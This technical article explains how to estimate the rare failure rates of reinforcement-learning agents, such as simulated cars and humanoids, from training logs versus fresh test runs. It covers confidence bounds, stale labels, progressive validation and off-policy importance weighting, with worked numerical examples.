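# Reusing Training Data to Evaluate the Safety of Learned Agents

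## The failure rate of a trained agent and the records that training leaves

Reusing training data for safety evaluation means using the record of what a learned system did during training to judge how safe the finished system is. The practice is used mostly in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software learns a task by trial and error. The software attempts the task many thousands of times, failing often at first, and the training program can save every attempt. To estimate how often the finished system will fail, engineers can run it many more times or use that record. New runs are the standard method, but a great many are needed when failures are rare. Using the record requires no further runs, but most of it describes earlier and worse versions of the system.

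### A car that learns to drive

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, for example, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained an agent (the learned system) to drive a car in a simulator called DonkeyCar. At each time step, the agent receives a small image from a front camera and sets the steering angle and throttle. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, here a neural network. After each action, the simulator returns a number called the reward, which combines a bonus for passing a waypoint, a small penalty for each time step, a penalty that grows with distance from the centre of the road, and a large penalty for leaving the road. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward.

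An episode is one run of the agent. It begins with the car at the start of a track and ends when the car crosses the finish line (a pass) or goes off the road (a failure). A program generates the tracks at random so that the agent cannot succeed by memorising one road. The shape of the track is the configuration, the starting situation that a tester can set. In DonkeyCar, it is a list of twelve commands, each with a value. For example, part of the list could be two units of straight road followed by three units of left curve at 15.2 degrees each, which makes a bend of 45.6 degrees. Biagiola and Tonella reject tracks that cross themselves, turn more sharply than 170 degrees, or are too easy. All the remaining tracks are drivable, so a crash can be attributed to the agent.

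The network changes throughout training, and engineers save copies of it, called checkpoints, along the way. The final agent is the version they intend to deploy, which need not be the last one saved. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured 50 checkpoints of a simulated humanoid trained to stay on its feet, and found that reliability did not rise steadily over training.

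Training also involves exploration noise, randomness added to the agent's actions so that it tries things it otherwise wouldn't. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues drew this noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.4. Their driving agent, in a different simulator, picked its actions at random according to the probabilities its policy assigned. When they made it always take the most probable action at test time, its failure probability dropped by roughly half, with no change to the network.

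### Failure as a random outcome

DonkeyCar is not deterministic, so the same agent can pass a track once and fail it the next time. Biagiola and Tonella therefore ran the agent ten times on each test track and counted the track as a failure only if the car left the road in more than half the runs.

Uesato and colleagues write the outcome of a run as c(x, Z). Here x is the configuration, and Z stands for all the randomness that the tester neither controls nor observes, whether it comes from the simulator or from the agent. The value of c is 1 if the run ends in a catastrophic failure and 0 if it does not. For a fixed track x, the probability that c(x, Z) = 1 is the failure probability of that track, written f\*(x). The failure rate of the agent is the average over all the tracks it will meet:

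p = E[c(X, Z)]

where X is a track drawn at random from the distribution in use, Z is drawn independently of it, and E denotes the expected value.

Suppose one track in 100 is hard, and the car fails on half its runs on hard tracks and once in 1,000 runs on the others. Then p = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.006, and the hard tracks account for more than four fifths of the failures. If the same car moved to a region where every track was hard, its failure rate would be 0.5. So p depends on both the agent and the distribution of configurations, and a figure measured under one distribution does not carry over to another.

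The failure rate also depends on what the tester counts as failure. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CORE-RL* that an agent can avoid all safety violations by ending every episode at once. They therefore count an episode as failed if the agent either misses its goal or exceeds its allowance of unsafe behaviour. If the tester counted only departures from the road as failures, a car that never moved would have a perfect record.

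### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Testers have two aims that are easy to confuse. The first is to find any circumstances in which the system violates its safety requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this falsification. The second is to estimate p. The survey also lists a task between these two, finding the most likely failure. Falsification helps engineers discover unknown failure modes, while the estimate matters for acceptance and certification.

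The two aims call for different tests. A tester who only wants a crash can choose the tracks. If the tester knew f\*(x) for every track, the quickest method would be to run the worst track repeatedly until the car failed, as Uesato and colleagues observe. In the example above, that takes two runs on average, compared with about 167 with randomly drawn tracks. An engineer can learn a lot from the resulting crash, but it leaves p unknown, because the tester would have found it just as fast if hard tracks made up one in a million of the roads in use. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make this point about language models in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, where they note that an input that triggers a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. A regulator can act on a good estimate of p, but an engineer learns little from it about which bends the car cannot handle.

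The usual measure of a search is the expected number of episodes until the first failure. For an estimate of the failure rate p, Uesato and colleagues ask how many runs it takes before the estimate is, with high probability, within a chosen factor of p, for instance between p/3 and 3p. They use a factor because how much an absolute error matters depends on p. An error of 0.001 hardly matters if p is 0.1, but it makes the estimate useless if p is 0.00001.

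### What fresh sampling costs

The simplest way to estimate p is to draw n new configurations from the distribution in use, run the final agent once on each, count the failures k, and report k/n. This method, called fresh sampling or vanilla Monte Carlo, is correct on average for any agent and requires no theory of how the agent works.

The error calculations require the runs to be independent. GS and colleagues draw every starting state and every disturbance separately and reset the simulator before each episode, so that nothing carries over. Independence is harder to achieve with physical robots, because trials may share a set-up, an operator or a stretch of continuous operation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that such trials may be correlated.

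If each run fails independently with probability p, the first failure occurs after 1/p runs on average. An appendix to *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies this to a policy that controls a Go2 robot and fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. Observing one failure takes roughly 2,800 runs on average, and observing 100 takes about 280,000.

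A single run yields 0 or 1 with variance p(1 − p), so the standard error of k/n is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, √((1 − p)/(np)), which is close to 1/√(np) when p is small. For a single run the ratio is √((1 − p)/p), and *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risk, notes that the required sample size grows with this ratio, becoming extremely large as p becomes tiny. Since np is the expected number of failures, precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester can expect to see. An expected 100 failures give a relative error of 10%, and an expected four give 50%. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reach the same result for language models, where measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one tenth of that rate takes about ten million runs.

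Often the tester sees no failures. The estimate k/n is then zero, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero too, which can't be right. A better approach is to find how large p could be before a clean record became surprising. The probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A tester who always reports this bound will underestimate the true p at most 5% of the time. *Physical AI* uses the exact formula and puts the bound at 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

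These are weak statements, and common practice does not establish much more. Biagiola and Tonella trained each agent until it had passed all of its last 100 episodes. Those episodes were not fresh runs of a fixed agent, and even 100 such runs without a failure would only have shown a failure rate below about 3%.

When some runs fail, the same reasoning leads to the Clopper–Pearson bound, which GS and colleagues use. This bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures in n runs would have a probability of 5%. For large n, it is about 3/n with no failures, 4.7/n with one, and 6.3/n with two.

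By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 3/ε runs without a failure to support the claim that p is below ε. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. That company would therefore have to drive 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that deployment was worthwhile.

Their humanoid experiments give a less extreme case. The median failure rate among the five agents they tested was 1 in 110,000, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. If the simulated car were equally reliable, fresh sampling would go as follows.

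| Fresh runs | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 91% | 330% |
| 110,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 300,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | 61% |
| 1,100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 32% |
| 11,000,000 | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

With 300,000 runs, more than in all of training, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − 1/110,000)^300,000, or about 6.5%. A tester who saw none could still correctly say that p is below 1 in 100,000, though only by a narrow margin. Reducing the chance of seeing no failures to under 5% takes about 330,000 runs. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run in a driving or robot simulator can last tens of seconds. At 30 seconds each, 300,000 runs would occupy one simulator for 104 days.

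Smaller evaluations with no failures give very little information about failures this rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures this by comparing how probable a clean record is under two candidate failure rates. For the car, 10,000 clean runs are 96% as probable at a failure rate of one in 110,000 runs as at half that rate, so they would barely change a tester's view of which rate is correct. After 300,000 clean runs the figure falls to 26%, which is real evidence for the lower rate, but collecting it takes more resources than training did.

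### What the training log holds

By that point the developers have already run a large set of episodes, which the training log records. In the full form that Xu and colleagues describe, each entry holds the configuration, the result (pass or fail), and every observation, action and reward. Uesato and colleagues use a shorter entry, with the configuration, the outcome, and some information about the agent that played the episode, namely how far training had progressed and how much exploration noise was active. Without that information, or at least the order of the episodes, an evaluator cannot tell a crash early in training from one that happened just before training ended.

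The training log is useful partly because using it takes no further simulator time, but mainly because it contains many failures. Biagiola and Tonella logged 11,274 training episodes for their driving agent. They discarded the first 30%, because an agent that still acts at random fails on almost any track, and 194 failures remained. If the final agent fails once in 110,000 runs, collecting that many failures from it would take about 21 million new runs.

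Whether old failures are relevant to the new agent is an empirical question. Biagiola and Tonella start from the intuition that the tracks on which weaker versions failed are also the critical ones for the finished agent. Uesato and colleagues similarly assume that earlier agents fail more often than the final one but in related ways, and they concede that their method is insufficient where this does not hold.

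Training records may not reflect the final agent's failure rate. Most entries come from earlier versions of the policy, and many come from a policy acting under exploration noise. The training tracks may also be distributed differently from those the agent meets in use. Uesato and colleagues, for example, trained their driving agent on sharper turns than it would face in testing because this made it more reliable. The agent also learned from the recorded episodes, so it may since have learned to handle a track on which it once crashed. A recorded pass or fail that no longer holds for the final agent is a stale label. When Xu and colleagues ran the final agent again on 5,162 tracks from a DonkeyCar log, about one outcome in ten had changed.

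The effect of stale labels depends on how the evaluator uses the log. If the evaluator treats the logged outcomes as evidence about p, every stale label directly affects the estimate. If the evaluator uses the log only to choose which tracks the final agent should drive next, a stale label mostly just wastes a run, because the final agent still produces the outcome that counts. Fresh sampling is slow, but it measures the final agent itself. Any use of the log should therefore be judged by whether its result holds for that agent and how many fresh runs it saves.

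## Counting failures in the training log

The simplest way to reuse a training log is to divide the number of failures in it by the number of episodes. The sample is often larger than any test the developers could run, but the agent kept changing during training.

Number the episodes from 1 to N, and let version t be the agent as it stood at the start of episode t. Write p_t for the probability that version t fails under training conditions, meaning the training tracks and the exploration noise of that moment. Let C_t be 1 if episode t ended in failure and 0 if it did not. The count is then

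(C_1 + C_2 + … + C_N) / N

and what it estimates is the average of p_1 to p_N. The quantity that matters for deployment is p, the final agent's failure rate in use, which need not be close to that average.

Suppose an agent trains for 100,000 episodes. It fails in 10% of the first 10,000, 1% of the next 40,000 and 0.1% of the rest, and the final agent also fails 0.1% of the time in use. The expected numbers of failures are 1,000, 400 and 50, which add up to 1,450, or 1.45% of all episodes. That is over 14 times the final agent's failure rate, and more than two thirds of the failures come from the first tenth of training.

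Because the log is large, the standard error of the counted failure rate is only about 0.04 percentage points, so a tester who mistook the log for a fresh sample would be very confident in a figure that is badly wrong. Longer training dilutes the early failures slowly. The agent would have to play another 1.3 million episodes at a 0.1% failure rate before the counted rate fell to twice the true rate.

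Counting only recent episodes can remove the bias, but the tester doesn't know when the failure rate stopped falling, and so doesn't know how many episodes to include. The count over the last 50,000 is right on average, with 50 expected failures and a relative standard error of 14%. A window of 60,000 includes 10,000 episodes from the earlier phase and gives 0.25% instead of 0.1%. A cautious window of 5,000 contains only five expected failures, which raises the relative standard error to 45%. Pardeshi, Wilder and Singh (2025) make the general point in *OEUVRE*, a paper on measuring models that learn continually, that a sliding window imposes a fixed trade-off between bias and variance. For very reliable agents, neither a short window nor a long one works well. The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested failed about once in 110,000 runs. At that rate, even its last 100,000 training episodes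 would contain less than one expected failure.

### Why the logged rate differs from the final rate

Agents usually get better with training, so including older versions usually raises the failure count, but the improvement isn't steady. Uesato and colleagues took their 50 humanoid checkpoints at even intervals, leaving out the start of training, and ran each one 160,000 times, for a total of 8 million runs and 231 days of processor time. Reliability went up and down from one checkpoint to the next, and keeping the last checkpoint would not have given a robust agent. Some of this variation must be measurement noise, because a checkpoint that fails once in 110,000 runs would be expected to fail only about 1.5 times in 160,000, and two of the checkpoints never failed.

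Uesato and colleagues suggest a reason why the unevenness is real. Late in training the agent fails so rarely that failures have little influence on what it learns, and nothing keeps pushing the failure rate down. Average reward, by contrast, usually rises fairly steadily. A reward curve that has levelled off is therefore poor evidence that the failure rate has settled. If the last version is worse than the ones just before it, a count over recent episodes will underestimate its failure rate.

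Exploration noise mostly pushes the count up as well. Since random actions roughly doubled the failure probability of Uesato and colleagues' driving agent, a log of such episodes would have shown about twice the tested rate even if the network had been in its final state throughout. (The direction isn't guaranteed. If failure includes missing a goal, a random action could sometimes free an agent that would otherwise have stayed stuck.)

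If the log records the noise level, a tester can restrict the count to episodes without noise. The humanoid's noise levels were evenly spaced from zero upwards, so some episodes had no noise. But if each of the 32 machines that generated experience had its own noise level, only one ran without noise, and it would have supplied about 8,600 of the 275,000 episodes. At one failure in 110,000 runs, the expected number of failures in those 8,600 episodes is 0.08.

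The logged failure rate can be too high or too low when training configurations differ from those in use. The car that fails half its runs on hard tracks and one in 1,000 on the others has a failure rate of 0.6% in use if one track in 100 is hard. If one training track in ten had been hard, the logged rate would be 5.1%. If none had been, it would be 0.1%, which would make the car look safer than it is.

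Developers choose training tracks to help the agent learn, so the training log can contain very few episodes on tracks the agent would meet in use. Training on sharper turns cut the failure probability of Uesato and colleagues' driving agent about 20-fold. But of the roughly 270,000 training episodes, fewer than 20 used a track that could occur under the test distribution, and none of those ended in failure. Even 19 episodes without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 15%, while the median failure rate of the five driving agents was about 1 in 1,000. Reweighting the tracks would not help, because a track that cannot occur under the test distribution gets a weight of zero.

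These errors can cancel. For instance, easy training tracks could offset the effect of exploration noise and leave the count close to p. The tester cannot tell from the log alone when this has happened.

The count gives a cautious upper bound on p if every logged version, under training conditions, was at least as likely to fail as the final agent in use, because the average of p_1 to p_N then can't be lower than p. The humanoid checkpoints give good reason to doubt this assumption. In the example with 100,000 episodes, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.5%. A tester could establish the same bound by running the final agent 200 times without a failure, and the agent has an 82% chance of passing all 200 runs. Even if the assumption holds, then, using the log saves only about 200 fresh runs.

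### When the count is unbiased

The count does correctly estimate the failure rate of one agent, although few developers would want to deploy it. This result comes from the theory of online learning, which studies programs that make a prediction on each new example and then learn from it.

It needs three conditions. Each configuration must be new and independent of everything that came before, it must come from the distribution in use, and the training program must record the outcome before the agent learns from the episode. Version t then depends only on episodes 1 to t − 1, while configuration t is independent of them. From the point of view of version t, episode t is a fresh test, and so

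E[C_t | episodes 1 to t − 1] = p_t

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) expresses the same intuition by noting that the cumulative loss of an online learner looks like a sum of errors on unseen data. Taking expectations on both sides and averaging over all N episodes gives

E[(C_1 + … + C_N) / N] = E[(p_1 + … + p_N) / N]

If the deployed agent is a version chosen at random from 1 to N, each with equal probability, the right-hand side is its expected failure rate, and the count is an unbiased estimate of that rate. The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) uses this identity as the first step of online-to-batch conversion, a family of methods for turning the successive versions of an online learner into one fixed predictor with a known guarantee. The identity holds for any learning algorithm and any kind of network.

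The variance of the estimate is also no larger than it would be from N new test runs, each with a newly drawn version. *Beating the Hold-Out*, by Blum, Kalai and Langford, proves this for the procedure, which it calls progressive validation. The difference C_t − p_t averages zero whatever happened in earlier episodes, so the errors of different episodes are uncorrelated and their variances add. The variance of the estimate is therefore the average of p_t(1 − p_t), divided by N. In the example, the standard error is 0.037 percentage points, against 0.038 for new runs.

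The method is appealing in its original setting because no example has to be set aside for testing. Blum and colleagues simulated a classification task in which a few more examples can turn a predictor barely better than guessing into an almost perfect one. On this task, progressive validation led to much more accurate predictors than holding examples back did.

The usual confidence bounds help little when failures are rare, even for the randomly chosen version. Blum and colleagues show that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, applies as it would to fresh data. With 95% confidence, the average of p_1 to p_N exceeds the failure rate in the log by at most √(ln 20 / 2N), or 0.39 percentage points for 100,000 episodes. This margin does not shrink when failures are rare, and reducing it to 1 in 100,000 would take about 15 billion episodes. Blum and colleagues also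 point to a version of the theorem by Littlestone whose margin is relative to the failure rate, which makes it better suited to rare failures.

Real training runs vary widely in how well they meet the conditions. The humanoid of Uesato and colleagues comes fairly close to meeting them. Its starting poses came from a fixed pool of 60 million, so a training run of 275,000 episodes would rarely repeat one, and the main remaining discrepancy is exploration noise. The driving agent almost completely fails the condition on the distribution. Some training programs also update the network in the middle of an episode, so the outcome can't be attributed to a single version of the network.

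Episodes are not independent if each one starts where the last ended, or if the program chooses tracks based on earlier failures. Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi (2024) explain in *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* that, with dependent data, the differences between observed and expected losses no longer average zero given the past, so the standard argument fails. They recover similar bounds by assuming that the dependence fades with time and that the online learner changes little at each step. But they add that there is no practical way to check whether dependence fades in an unknown process without already knowing something else about it.

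We can't infer the last version's failure rate from any of this, because the identity is about an average over 100,000 versions. If the last version failed every time, the average in the example would rise by only 0.001 percentage points. The agent produced by the final update also played none of the logged episodes.

Orabona describes several ways to get one predictor from many versions, but they rely on things a trained agent lacks. When the expected loss is a convex function of the parameters, averaging the parameters of all the versions gives a predictor whose expected loss is no higher than the versions' average. The failure rate of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so an average of many driving networks might not be able to drive. One can also choose the best version with separate validation data, but for an agent this requires new runs.

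The remaining option is to deploy a randomly chosen version. In the example, one car in ten would then receive one of the first 10,000 versions, which fail 10% of the time. A developer could limit the draw to the last 50,000 versions, provided they fixed this range before looking at the outcomes. The failures counted over those episodes would then give a fair estimate for the draw as a whole, under training conditions. Any one version drawn could still be considerably worse than the average, given how uneven the humanoid checkpoints were.

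Pardeshi and colleagues tackle the current version directly. They observe that the known bounds for the running average apply to the loss averaged over time and not to the loss of the model as it now stands. Their own estimator, OEUVRE, tests each new example on both the current version and the one before it. In the notation used above, the running estimate L_t is

L_t = C_t + (1 − γ_t)(L_{t−1} − C′_t)

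where C′_t is the outcome of the previous version on the same example, and γ_t is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly old evidence fades. When γ_t is 0, the estimate changes only by the measured difference between the two versions. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the estimate converges on the error of the current model if each new example changes the model less and less. They tested it on regression, classification and similar tasks, where running a second model on an example is cheap. With a driving agent, the previous version would have to drive the same track again. Ordinary training logs don't contain these extra runs, collecting them would double the simulator time, and chance differences between two runs on one track would add noise to every comparison.

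### Logged outcomes that no longer hold

Xu and colleagues checked the outcomes in three agents' training logs by running each final agent again on about 89% of the configurations in its log. One agent parks a car between other vehicles, one keeps a humanoid upright for 300 simulator steps, and the third drives in DonkeyCar. The humanoid agent is different from the one Uesato and colleagues tested, and it falls far more often.

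| Agent | Configurations run again | Fail became pass | Pass became fail | Labels changed | Logged failure rate | Final agent's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 91 (2.0%) | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 845 (7.9%) | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 518 (10.0%) | 11.5% | 12.8% |

The humanoid's logged failure rate is close to its final rate, although most of its failure labels are wrong for the final agent. The rate barely changed because 439 configurations went from fail to pass and 406 went from pass to fail. An engineer who used the log's failures, about 740 among these configurations, as a list of poses the final agent can't handle would be wrong about roughly 59% of them. The list would also omit about 57% of the poses on which the final agent fell, because the log recorded them as passes.

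By the same calculation, the final agent passed about 60% of the logged failures in Parking and 38% in DonkeyCar. This is hard to see from the overall share of changed labels, which was only 2% in Parking, because nearly all the labels were passes to begin with. Biagiola and Tonella had encountered a related problem earlier, when they replayed training configurations on three finished agents and triggered an average of only one or two failures per agent.

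The log overestimated the final agent's failure rate in Parking and underestimated it in DonkeyCar. The Parking log's rate was nearly twice the final agent's, as one would expect if older versions were worse. In DonkeyCar, the tracks were the same, so the configurations can't explain the difference, and exploration noise would normally have made the logged rate too high. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 291 to 227 would occur less than 1% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the final version was somewhat worse on these tracks than the versions that had driven them in training. Uesato and colleagues saw this kind of reversal among their checkpoints.

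However, a label can change without any change in the agent. If an agent fails on a configuration with probability f, two runs will disagree with probability 2f(1 − f), and the failure is equally likely to come first or second. Suppose the humanoid never changed, fell 41% of the time on 17% of the poses, and never fell on the others. Its logged failure rate would be 7%, and running every pose again would change about 877 labels, half in each direction. This is close to the 845 changes that Xu and colleagues observed.

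This does not establish that chance caused the humanoid's changes, because real improvement on some poses and real deterioration on others would look the same in the table. Xu and colleagues ran each configuration once and acknowledge that labels from single runs are noisy. Separating the two causes would take repeated runs on every configuration. The distinction matters most to an engineer looking for weaknesses. A pose on which the agent falls 41% of the time is still a weakness even if the agent stays up on the second attempt, so some labels that look stale may have identified real weaknesses.

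The logged failure rates in the table were off by between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points, which is tolerable when estimating p for agents that fail in several percent of their runs. But for an agent that fails once in 110,000 runs, an error of 0.4 points would be about 440 times the failure rate itself. Rerunning the logged configurations removes the errors caused by older versions of the agent and exploration noise, but it takes as many runs as a fresh sample of the same size and tests the agent only on configurations from its own training.

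## Reweighting logged episodes to match the final agent

The failure count in a training log is wrong for the final agent largely because other policies played the episodes. Off-policy evaluation tries to correct for this by estimating how one policy would perform from episodes that another policy played. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, an early treatment for reinforcement learning by Precup, Sutton and Singh, relates the problem to importance sampling, an older statistical technique. Importance sampling gives more weight to episodes that the final agent would have been likely to play and less weight to the others.

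Suppose a logged version of the driving agent steered left with probability 0.2 in some situation, and the final agent would do so with probability 0.6. The final agent is three times as likely to steer left, so the logged action counts three times.

### The weight of an episode

Write π(a|s) for the probability that the final agent takes action a in situation s, and π_t(a|s) for the same probability under version t, including its exploration noise. If version t played an episode of H steps, the importance weight of that episode is the product of the ratios at every step:

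W_t = [π(a_1|s_1) / π_t(a_1|s_1)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H) / π_t(a_H|s_H)]

The estimate of the failure rate is then the weighted average of the logged outcomes:

(W_1 C_1 + W_2 C_2 + … + W_N C_N) / N

To see why this is right on average, consider the probability P_t(τ) that version t plays one particular episode τ. It is the probability of the starting configuration, times the probability of each action, times the probability of each response by the simulator. Only the actions depend on the policy. When we divide the final agent's probability P(τ) by P_t(τ), everything else cancels and W_t remains. Summing over all possible episodes gives

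E[W_t C_t] = Σ P_t(τ) × [P(τ) / P_t(τ)] × C(τ) = Σ P(τ) C(τ) = p

The tester therefore doesn't need to know how the simulator works. If the training tracks are distributed differently from those in use, the configurations need a separate weight. The derivation also treats the final agent as fixed in advance. Ying, Hao and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the weighted average is unbiased when the policy is independent of the logged episodes, but an agent that learned from those episodes is not independent of them.

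### What the log must contain

The log must record every action and the probability with which the version of the agent running at the time chose it. The short log entries that Uesato and colleagues used are not enough, because they leave out the actions. If the developers saved the actions but not the probabilities, they can recompute the probabilities from checkpoints, provided they saved one for each version. Otherwise they have to estimate the probabilities from the actions, which introduces a bias.

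The logged policies must also have had some chance of taking every action that the final agent might take. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this a coverage condition; statisticians often call it support. Reweighting cannot make up for an action that never occurs in the data. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that where support is missing, the weighted average underestimates any quantity that can't be negative. This error is cautious when the quantity is a reward, but when it is a failure rate, the agent looks safer than it is. If half of the final agent's crashes follow a braking manoeuvre that no earlier version tried, the estimate will miss that half however long the log is.

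A tester can reverse the direction of the error by weighting the passes instead and subtracting the result from 1. Missing support then makes the agent look worse. For a reliable agent, though, the tester must estimate a number very close to 1 to within a tiny margin, and the weights usually vary too much for that.

### How the weights collapse over long episodes

Suppose the final agent always takes the same action in a given situation, and the logged policy was the same agent with exploration noise. At each of 100 steps, the logged policy took the final agent's action with probability 0.95. An episode with even one different action gets a weight of zero. The chance that all 100 actions match is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and each matching episode gets a weight of 1/0.95^100, or about 169.

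Of 10,000 logged episodes, about 59 match the final agent throughout. If the agent's failure rate is 0.001, those 59 will contain 0.06 failures on average. About 94% of the time, the tester will see no failures and estimate the failure rate as zero. If one failure appears, the estimate is 169/10,000, which is 17 times the true rate. The method is unbiased because these errors average out over many logs, but testers don't have many logs. Running the final agent 59 times would give about as much information and take half an hour at 30 seconds a run.

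The next table gives the number of matching episodes in a log of 10,000 for other episode lengths and other degrees of agreement.

| Chance of the final agent's action at each step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3,585 | 59 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 8,179 | 3,660 | 490 |
| 0.999 | 9,802 | 9,048 | 7,407 |

Jiang and Xie express the same problem as a bound. If no single ratio exceeds C, the number of episodes of H steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to C^H. They call this the curse of horizon, and note that C^H stays moderate only if C gets closer to 1 as episodes get longer. Their example is a task with one situation and two actions, where the logged policy chooses at random. A modest amount of data contains enough information to judge any policy in this task, yet after 20 steps the weight of a matching episode is 2^20, about a million.

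Reweighting is even harder for continuous actions such as steering angles and throttle settings. A final agent without randomness will almost never match a noisy log exactly. If both policies are random, the weights are ratios of probability densities, and according to *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026), their variance can become infinite even for policies as simple as normal distributions. Suppose two policies steer with the same spread but their average angles differ by 0.3 standard deviations at every step. The mean squared weight over 100 steps is e^9, or about 8,100, so 10,000 logged episodes provide roughly as much information as one fresh run.

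This problem may not be visible in the log. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance of the weight rises from 2.8 at four steps to 256 at 16 steps and 5.8 billion at 64. When the variance is estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes, the estimate for 64 steps is lower than the one for 32, even though the true variance is higher, because episodes with enormous weights are too rare to appear in the sample. A tester who computed a standard error from such a sample would badly underestimate it.

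### Repairs and what they cost

The cheapest repair is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

(W_1 C_1 + … + W_N C_N) / (W_1 + … + W_N)

The estimate then always lies between 0 and 1. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed data, these self-normalised weights make the estimate biased but can greatly reduce its variance, and the bias disappears as the amount of data grows. In the example with 59 matching episodes, the formula gives the plain failure rate among them. This removes the error from having a few more or fewer matches than expected, but the estimate still relies on only 59 episodes. If a single episode has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that episode's outcome, 0 or 1.

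Per-step weights multiply each reward only by the ratios up to the step when it arrived, so later actions add no noise. This helps when the tester is totaling something that accrues during the episode, such as time spent too close to other cars. It doesn't help with a crash that ends the episode, because there are no later actions to leave out. Even for ordinary rewards, the gain can be too small. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) applied per-step weights to simulated robots with episodes of 1,000 steps. The estimates either vanished or varied wildly, even though 90% of the logged actions came from the policy being evaluated.

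Another approach is to fit a value model that predicts q(s, a), the chance that the final agent will eventually fail if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its own policy. Fitted Q-evaluation, which Jiang and Xie describe, starts from an arbitrary guess at q. For each logged step, it adds the failure observed at that step (0 or 1) to the current guess for the next situation, averaged over the actions the final agent would take there. It then fits a new model to these totals and repeats. Finally, the tester averages the predictions over the starting configurations.

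This avoids the product of ratios. An episode in which an early version drove badly for 40 steps still contains information about what happens at a certain bend, which the model can use if the final agent reaches that bend. However, this approach introduces a bias of unknown size. Jiang and Li (2015) observe in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the error from choosing the wrong kind of model generally cannot be estimated from the data. For an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs, an average prediction error of 0.001 is as large as the failure rate itself.

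The model's input must also include everything that affects what happens next. One small camera image, for example, doesn't show how fast a car is moving. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that when such information is missing, the variance of general-purpose methods usually grows exponentially with episode length, even when they combine weights with a model.

Jiang and Li's doubly robust estimator is a combination of this kind. Let v(s) be the average of q(s, a) over the actions the final agent would take, let r_h be the ratio of action probabilities at step h, and let c_h be 1 if the failure occurs at that step and 0 otherwise. Working backwards from the end of the episode, with D_{H+1} = 0, the tester computes

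D_h = v(s_h) + r_h × [c_h + D_{h+1} − q(s_h, a_h)]

and averages D_1 over the logged episodes. The model makes a prediction and the weights correct only its error. The result is unbiased even if the model is bad, provided the action probabilities are known and the model was fitted on separate episodes. If the model is good, the quantity in brackets is usually small, so large weights do less damage. On Mountain Car, a standard test task in which a weak engine must rock a car back and forth to get it up a hill, Jiang and Li used episodes of 100 steps and a logged policy that acted at random. Their estimator was more accurate than per-step weights, with or without self-normalisation, for all four policies they evaluated. Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, later extended it and often reduced the squared error by further orders of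 magnitude.

The model can remove only some of the variance. Jiang and Li prove that, without assumptions about which histories lead to equivalent situations, the variance of any unbiased estimate is at least a sum of terms that contain the squared weights. A doubly robust estimate with a perfect model reaches this bound, and its remaining variance comes from randomness in the environment, such as a gust of wind. If failures are so rare that the fitted model predicts almost zero everywhere, the estimate comes almost entirely from the correction and behaves much like the weighted average it was meant to improve.

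The tester can also replace the product with one ratio per situation and action. This ratio is how often the final agent would be in that situation and take that action, divided by how often the logged policies did. The tester has to estimate these frequencies, usually by learning how the environment behaves.

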